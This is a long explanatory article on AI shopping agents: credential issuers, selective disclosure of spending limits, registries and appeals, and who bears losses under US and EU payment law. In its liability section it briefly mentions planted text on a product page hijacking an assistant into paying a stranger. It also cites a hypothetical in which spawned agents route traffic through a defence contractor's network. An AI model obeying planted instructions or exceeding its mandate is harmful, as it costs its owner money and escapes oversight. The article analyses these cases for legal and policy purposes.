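An agent with credentials from two issuers could keep trading through nearly every outage if the issuers fail independently. If each is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, both are down together for about 30 seconds a year. A second issuer doesn't help if both rent servers from the same cloud company and that company fails.

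More issuers also give a fraudster more chances. If five issuers each wrongly admit 1% of dishonest applicants, and their mistakes are independent, a dishonest applicant who tries all five has about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of getting at least one credential. The issuers could limit this by sharing their refusals, but then one issuer's mistaken refusal would count against an honest developer at the others.

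Web browsers have used trust lists for decades to decide which companies may vouch for websites. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar obtained false certificates for Google and other sites, and browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists. The system could recover because browsers had other issuers to rely on. But the lists also made a few browser makers very powerful, because an issuer they don't list is almost useless. Shops would probably rely on a few popular lists too, so a shared trust list would move some of the registry's power to whoever maintains the list.

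Cutting off a bad agent takes longer when there are several issuers. A reasonable compromise would let any listed issuer suspend an agent everywhere for 24 hours, after which the suspension would lapse unless the agent's own issuer confirmed it. A rival issuer could abuse this rule, but only briefly, and others could see which issuer had ordered the suspension.

Indicio's proposal would still involve fees, because an issuer that has paid for an identity check can charge partners to verify the result. Competition between issuers might keep the price down. On 8 September 2026, five US regulators removed one obstacle by issuing a joint statement that lets banks accept digital credentials in their customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*.

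### Proving the $20 limit without the $200 one

Credentials for agents can contain a lot of information. A report by the World Bank and the UN's telecoms agency recommends that every grant of authority record who gave it, whom the agent acts for, what the agent may do, within what limits and for how long, and whether the agent may pass that authority on. A shop selling one box of tablets needs very little of this information. If the shop knew the customer's household had $200 a month to spend, it might push larger orders.

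*Selective disclosure* lets the holder of a credential show some of its contents and hide the rest. One common method uses hashes. For the household assistant it could work like this:

1. The owner's bank writes down each fact separately: the agent's public key, the end date, the limit of $20 a purchase and the limit of $200 a month.
2. The bank adds a different long random number to each fact and computes a hash of each pair.
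3. The bank signs the list of hashes. It gives the assistant the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
4. The assistant puts a $14 box in its basket. The shop asks for proof that it may spend that much, and sends a nonce.
5. The assistant sends the signed list of hashes. It reveals its key, the end date and the $20 limit, with the three random numbers that belong to them. It also signs the nonce and the shop's name with its private key.
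6. The shop checks that the bank is on its trust list and that the bank's signature is valid. It recomputes the three hashes and finds them on the signed list. It then checks the end date and the assistant's signature, and confirms that $14 is no more than $20.

The shop also receives the hash of the monthly limit. As with AP2's hashed baskets, the random number keeps the shop from finding the limit by hashing every likely amount. The random number is 128 bits long, so it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

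Whoever releases the money still has to keep track of the monthly total. The shop could also raise the price of the box to $20, since it knows the assistant can pay that much. Indicio describes a stricter check in which the shop learns only that the assistant may spend the amount needed. One way to do this is with the zero-knowledge proofs that Acharya proposed for agent payments.

Shops could still recognise the assistant by comparing records, because it presents the same key and the same list of hashes each time. The bank can prevent this by issuing, say, 20 single-use credentials a month, each with its own key and random numbers. A compact status list for a million households would then grow from 125 kB to 2.5 MB, which shops could easily download every day.

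This protection achieves little for dishwasher tablets, because the shop needs a delivery address anyway. It is more useful for things that aren't shipped, such as data, news articles or medical advice.

Selective disclosure is established technology, but its use by agents is at an early stage. Biometric Update reports that Indicio has demonstrated an AI agent checking a person's credential, but still only plans for agents to identify one another and prove delegated authority.

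### What competition and privacy authorities want

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warns of risks where a single company governs the technical standards that agents need, in an opinion of 17 July 2026 summarised in its *AI agents*. New companies may also have to follow standards they had no part in writing. The authority puts the combined market share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84%. A shop could therefore admit only those three companies' agents and lose little business today, though this would keep every newcomer out.

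The authority recommends open standards that companies develop transparently and collaboratively, so that no dominant company controls them. It would rather start with existing law and soft guidance than with new rules. It cites the European Commission's interim measures against Meta, which aim to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp, as a sign that regulators are already watching.

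Existing British law could also apply to an unfair registry. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* notes that a dominant platform could break competition law if it favours its own services or sets discriminatory access terms. The International Center for Law & Economics counters that combining AI tools with existing services may improve quality and reduce transaction costs. A card network that checks the agent and the payment together is a plausible example, because it saves the shop a second check.

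Data-protection law is in tension with fraud prevention. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, wants firms to work out how to establish whether they are dealing with an agent, what consents exist and what the agent may do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. It also plans to work with industry and other regulators on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). But a March 2026 paper by the FCA and three other British regulators favours giving agents data only on a need-to-know basis, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*.

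The two aims are compatible if a firm can check one fact without collecting the others, as in the $20 example. They conflict over monitoring, because a registry would want to keep a long history of each agent's purchases. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) says the UK's data-protection regulator expects these products to protect privacy from the outset. He promises guidance for spring 2027. Until then, a registry that monitors purchases would be wise to record only the agent, the amount and the type of shop, and to delete the records after a fixed period.

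### Admission rules and a right of appeal

An agent maker that a registry has wrongly excluded could complain to a competition authority or sue, but it needs an answer within days. Amazon's case against Perplexity has lasted more than a year without a final ruling. A small company could easily go out of business in that time, so the registry needs its own appeals process.

A registry's owner also has a reason to be too strict, because shops will blame it for admitting a fraudulent agent, but most will never know if it excludes an honest one. The shops lose the revenue from excluded agents, not the owner. In Darwinium's survey, organisations estimated that blocking legitimate bots cost them an average of $3 million a year in revenue, though Darwinium has a commercial interest in that figure.

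A registry should publish its criteria, which would make unfair refusals easier to spot. It should also give written reasons, decide within a fixed time and let someone outside the company that runs it hear appeals, especially if that company makes agents. When an agent may be stealing, the registry has to suspend it before the hearing. But mistakenly suspending an assistant that serves 100,000 households would stop about 330,000 purchases in a week, so the hearing has to follow soon.

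## Who bears the loss when an agent errs

A shop or bank can use a registry to find the company that operates an agent, but that doesn't settle who pays for a wrong order. The owner, the operator, the bank or the shop could end up with the loss. The United States has no general law written for AI agents that pay, so who bears the loss depends on the law of agency, which covers anyone who acts for someone else, and on older rules for each payment method.

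### Authority that outlasts its withdrawal

*Actual authority* is what an agent reasonably understands the principal to have told it that it may do. An employee who may spend up to $20 has actual authority for a $14 order but not for a $190 one. *Apparent authority* is what the other party reasonably believes the agent may do, based on the principal's words or conduct. If a shop reasonably believes on that basis that the employee may place an order, the principal has to honour it, even if the employee was privately told not to order anything.

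Suppose a household's owner has told a shop that the assistant does the buying. On the twelfth, the owner dismisses the assistant but tells only the operator. On the thirteenth, the shop accepts another $14 order from the assistant, which no longer has actual authority but still has apparent authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, apparent authority lasts until the shop can no longer reasonably believe that the assistant has actual authority. The owner could have prevented the loss by sending one message to the shop, which had no reason to suspect the dismissal.

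This reasoning is weaker when the shop can easily check the assistant's permission. If the shop could have looked it up on a status list in a fraction of a second, it may struggle to show that relying on last month's permission was reasonable. An owner can also approve an unauthorised order afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. Keeping and using the tablets would normally count as approval.

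Software fits this law awkwardly. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, because only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's assistant. On this view, the household's legal agent would be the operator, if anyone. If the assistant is only the owner's tool, it can't exceed its authority, so a $190 order is the owner's own order.

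### Contracts that no person read

US law has long accepted that software can make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person's review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because software made it, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. That condition doesn't settle the cases people will dispute, where the owner denies that the action was theirs.

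The uniform act also lets people undo some mistakes. Someone who types 22 boxes instead of two into a shop's automated checkout can cancel if the checkout gave no chance to correct the number. They must report the error promptly, follow the shop's reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from the goods. But the rule covers an error by an individual, so the owner probably can't use it if the assistant types 22.

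### Regulation E and the household's debit card

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's account, but not credit cards or wires. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

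An exception removes most agents' mistakes from the definition. If a consumer gives someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised unless the consumer has told the bank that they are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, this applies even when a relative or co-worker does more than the consumer allowed, and the consumer bears the whole loss.

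The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent isn't one. The owner pays for an agent's ordinary mistake whether a court decides that the operator or the owner initiated the payment. If the operator initiated it, the exception applies because the owner gave the operator access. If the owner initiated it, using the agent as a tool, the payment doesn't count as unauthorised.

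If the assistant misreads "fragrance-free" and buys the scented tablets for $19, the bank owes nothing because it carried out the instruction it received. The owner has to ask the shop or the operator for a refund.

The owner also pays if the operator's software loses track of the $20 limit and orders $190 of tablets. This case is very close to the co-worker example in the commentary. The owner would have a better argument if the bank had issued a token that worked only up to $20, because the owner would never have given anyone the means to spend more and the bank would have failed to enforce its own restriction. The regulation doesn't address that arrangement directly.

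Hijacking is harder, because it covers several kinds of attack. If a thief breaks into the operator's servers, copies the owner's token and empties the account, the owner is well protected. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if a hacker makes it with account details stolen from the computers of a company the consumer had shared them with. The FAQs are a guide to compliance, so a court need not follow them, but they fit the regulation's wording well.

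If planted text on a product page makes the assistant send $20 to a stranger, a bank could call this a case of exceeded authority, because the thief never had the token and the assistant paid with access the owner had given it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) describes a related conflict, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into handing over a login. On the regulation's plain wording the customer "furnished" the access, but the official interpretation treats the transfer as unauthorised. That interpretation protects a customer when a thief obtains the means of access, but doesn't clearly do so when the thief only gives instructions to software that already has it. Banks also generally treat a payment as authorised if a fraudster persuades the customer to send it personally, so they would again be favoured if the assistant counted as the owner's tool and its payments as the owner's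 own.

After an owner dismisses the assistant, who bears the loss depends on whether the owner has told the bank. If the owner told only the operator and the assistant spends the remaining $80, the owner bears the loss as far as the bank is concerned. Transfers made after the owner tells the bank are unauthorised, unless the owner benefits by keeping the goods.

### What counts as telling the bank

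The owner can notify the bank by phone, in person or in writing. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, notice takes effect once the consumer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, whether or not a particular employee receives it. A letter counts as notice when the consumer posts it.

Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, treated a representative's transactions as authorised until the customer had told the bank and the bank had had a "reasonable opportunity" to act, unless the law provided otherwise. That delay hardly matters with a human bookkeeper, but an agent making two $20 purchases a minute could spend $400 in ten minutes. Regulation E's wording includes no such grace period, so for consumer transfers the bank would probably have to bear the $400 loss.

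Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, that someone else can notify the bank on the consumer's behalf. The bank may ask for proof that the third party represents the consumer. A cancel button in a wallet app could therefore count as notice if the wallet company passes the message on. The regulation also treats a bank as notified once it knows of circumstances that make an unauthorised transfer likely. If a bank learns that intruders control an operator's servers, it may have to act before each household calls.

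Reporting quickly also limits what the owner pays when a thief has the card or code. The owner owes at most $50 if they report the loss within two business days of discovering it, and at most $500 if they take longer. In one of Benton's examples, a consumer learns of a theft on Monday, the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the consumer calls the bank on Friday. The bank can charge the consumer $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second. If the owner ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days, there is no cap on what they owe for transfers after that point, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have stopped them. This unlimited liability is a danger for a household that adopted an assistant to avoid thinking about purchases.

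Bank lawyers see less doubt about liability than the hijacking case suggests. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* calls disputes between users and their banks largely settled, because someone who hands over credentials is responsible for how they are used until the bank is told otherwise. That is right when an agent misreads instructions or exceeds its limits, but the article is too confident about agents hijacked by planted text. The National Law Review reports that regulators think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

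Companies have less protection than households. Their payment orders, and wire transfers in general, are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, as enacted by each state. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound even by an unauthorised order. A company whose agent approves $50,000 a week would rely mainly on its own controls.

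### Credit cards and European payments

US credit card law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama cardholder had let a business associate charge up to $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and the court made the cardholder pay, although he had written to American Express asking it not to let the account exceed $1,000. A spending limit known only to the user and their AI agent would presumably not protect the user either.

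Telling the card company may not end the owner's liability either. In *Walker Bank v. Jones* (1983), two women told their bank that they would no longer pay for their husbands' purchases. The Utah Supreme Court held them liable because the husbands still had cards in their own names and shops could reasonably rely on those cards. An owner who dismisses an agent should therefore also have the card company replace the card number.

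Credit cards protect the customer better when the complaint is about the goods. A cardholder can dispute a charge for something they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. The scented tablets are an uncertain case, because the shop delivered what the assistant ordered. If the cardholder wins, the shop usually bears the loss. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the card issuer refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the shop through a *chargeback* unless the shop can show that the purchase was properly authorised.

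Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015/2366), a payment made without the payer's consent is unauthorised, and the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank has the burden of proof, and a record that somebody used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to meet it. After a loss or theft, the customer pays at most €50, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, and nothing for payments made after they notify the bank.

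An owner in Lisbon could therefore argue that they never consented to anything over €20, which is a stronger position than an American's. The bank could reply that the payment used a method of consent the owner had agreed with it, and that giving an agent a password may have been grossly negligent. The directive also gives customers a right to a refund for payments that go through the shop, such as card payments, if they never approved an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably expect. Hotel and car-hire bills are the usual examples, but a $190 order for tablets might qualify too.

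The table shows who would probably bear the loss at first. The owner might still recover it from the operator.

| What happened | US debit card or transfer | US credit card | EU payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misread the instruction | Owner | Owner, unless a dispute over the goods succeeds | Owner, who can usually return the goods |
| It broke the $20 limit | Owner | Probably the owner | Unclear |
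| A thief used a stolen token | Bank, above the owner's capped share | Issuer or shop, above $50 | Bank, above €50 |
| Planted text made it pay a stranger | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| It paid after the owner told only the operator | Owner | Probably the owner | Probably the owner |
| It paid after the owner told the bank | Bank | Issuer or shop, unless apparent authority continued | Bank |

### What banks and shops have put in their terms

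Several US companies, including Citi, Chase and Wells Fargo, rewrote their terms in late 2026 to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Under Wells Fargo's new section, customers use agents "at your own risk" and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor them, according to the National Law Review, which interprets the section as treating every payment an agent starts as authorised. In its own summary, the bank says only that requests "may be treated" as the customer's. TechRadar reports that PNC and Citizens made changes like Citi's, while customers who use Citi's in-house AI tools take on no extra liability. The retailer Target now treats purchases made through an agent as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

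When an agent misreads instructions or exceeds its limits, the banks' terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already provides. Terms that would take away the customer's legal protection have no effect, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement in which a consumer waives a right the act confers. The CFPB adds that a contract that tries to restrict those rights violates the act. A bank also can't increase the customer's share of the loss because the customer was careless, even if the customer wrote a PIN on the card.

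According to TechRadar, the new terms leave customers at fault even if somebody hacks the agent. If a bank applied them to payments made by a thief who stole a token from the operator, it would probably lose the dispute. It might still keep the money in many cases, because customers who read that everything is their responsibility may never complain. Those who do complain have a right to a prompt investigation, and the bank can't insist that they contact the shop first.

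Clear terms are useful if they also explain how to stop an agent. The National Law Review advises banks to have staff record the agent's name and provider when a customer calls. It also advises banks to be able to replace credentials and reset registered devices on request. Otherwise, a customer could give valid notice and the agent could keep spending.

A company can protect its customers more than the law requires. American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by an AI, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026. That would cover the scented tablets, a loss the law mostly leaves to the owner, though some agents and mistakes may not qualify. Such protection may not cost the company much. In a hypothetical case where one purchase in 200 went wrong and the company refunded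 each of those in full, it would spend half a per cent of what agents spent. The company would also have a reason to find out which agents make the most mistakes.

### Who has the evidence

The outcome of many disputes will depend on what each party can prove. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that the hard cases will be those in which there is no thief: the shop relied on an apparently valid order, the operator says its agent stayed within its settings, and the user says the purchase was a mistake.

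If the owner disputes the $19 box, the shop can use the signed mandate to show that the owner allowed purchases up to $20 there. The owner's best evidence is the instruction "fragrance-free", which is in the records of the operator, the company the owner might want to sue. Visa requires operators to verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records, but that doesn't by itself give the user a copy. Users should get one automatically. For companies, Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* suggests checking whether their contracts with agent platforms give them access to the logs they would need in a dispute.

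### Making operators pay

The operator is often the party best able to prevent a mistake, because it chose the model, wrote the software and can fix it. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York state enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports that the attorney also warned that an agent's terms of service might not fully protect its maker from product liability claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

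But product liability may be a poor way to recover money. In most US states, someone who has lost only money, without an injury or damage to other property, generally can't recover it in a product liability claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, but it also excludes purely financial loss. A family could claim for an allergic reaction to the tablets but not for the $19. Contract claims can cover purely financial loss, though operators write the contracts and can try to limit what they owe.

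Another objection to holding operators liable for every error is practical, because one fault can repeat across many users. If 100,000 households each received one wrong $19 box, the refunds would come to $1.9 million in a day, which a large company could pay but a small developer could not. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, would discourage the use of agents unless operators had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports on one possible answer, the Agentic Risk Standard, which proposes escrow and insurance-style protection against agents' errors. But an insurer would need to know how often each agent fails, and an update could change that rate overnight.

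Nirav Kamdar, the chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, suggests in Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, that a customer who failed to set suitable limits could be responsible for the loss, while the regulated company behind the agent could pay if the agent went outside a clear mandate. This seems the most workable rule for broken limits, because anyone can compare $190 with a $20 limit. It also gives operators a reason to enforce limits in ordinary code. It does little for the scented tablets, which were within the mandate. Operators might also respond by encouraging users to sign very loose mandates.

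### A company for the agents to run

Suing operators becomes harder when many agents from different makers contribute to one mistake. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that spawns 17 copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection and consults other companies' agents. One of the agents routes the traffic through a defence contractor's network, and months later the FBI arrives. No one can tell which agent approved the routing, and some of the agents no longer exist.

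One proposal is a new legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, and an action taken without it would not legally count as the A-corp's. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to others. If a bargain-hunting A-corp ordered the wrong tablets, the shop or the household could claim against its assets, however many programs had taken part.

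Arbel and colleagues expect the managers of an A-corp to avoid conduct that leads to damages, and to share control only with AIs they trust, because an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal. A-corps that managed this badly would run out of money and disappear.

An A-corp with little money has little to lose, so someone could put $500 into one, let it cause $10,000 of losses and abandon it. Ordinary companies create the same problem, which is why businesses in some trades must hold capital or insurance. Under the proposal, human owners could still be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but the victim would have to show that. Requiring a minimum amount of capital would help, but it would keep out some small developers. The incentive argument also assumes that the AI weighs future losses sensibly. The threat of a fine wouldn't have stopped an agent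 from misreading a label, because the agent didn't weigh any losses when it made that mistake.

Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough, so legislators would have to require A-corps. That is a lot of law for household shopping, where a named, insured operator could already solve most of the problem.

### Contracts with a kill switch

Blycha and colleagues would tie agents to existing people and companies instead. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each agent as a legal object linked to at least one identified legal person. A *smart legal instrument*, a contract written partly in a form that software can apply, would govern the agent, and a system would check the instrument when the agent acts. The instrument can also bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment.

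A "legal kill switch" would end the agent's legal authority as well as its technical access. For the household, this could close the gap between telling the operator and telling everyone else. If the law treated an entry in the register as notice to all shops, a shop that accepted an order on the thirteenth could no longer claim that the agent had apparent authority.

That would work only for parties inside the system. A shop that never consults the register would keep accepting orders, and it would be harsh to treat a small foreign shop as having notice of an entry it had never heard of. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the framework are a limit, and they list legislation and empirical testing among the open questions. Many disputes over who pays also depend on whether somebody acted reasonably, which is much harder for software to check than an amount or a date.

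### Terms for arbitration

The Legal Context Protocol comes from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private alternatives to court cases. The protocol is meant to attach legal terms to agents' actions, so that each transaction has a usable record of the deal. The record of an order for tablets, for example, might show which terms applied and where the parties would take a dispute.

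The case for such records extends beyond one protocol. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Finance Monitor Podcast*, Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, and the law professor David Hoffman see proving what an agent agreed to as a major difficulty. They expect arbitration to become more important as agents use irreversible payments, such as stablecoins. An arbitrator could, for example, decide whether an escrow contract should release $14 to a shop when the buyer says the box arrived empty.

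But a household may never have agreed to arbitrate. If its agent accepts a shop's arbitration clause, the owner could lose access to a court without having seen the clause, and the uniform act's rule on contracts that nobody reviewed would favour the shop. The AAA also earns fees from arbitration, and a hearing would cost far more than a box of tablets. The owner should have to approve any such clause personally when setting up the agent, and small disputes would need a cheap refund procedure before arbitration.
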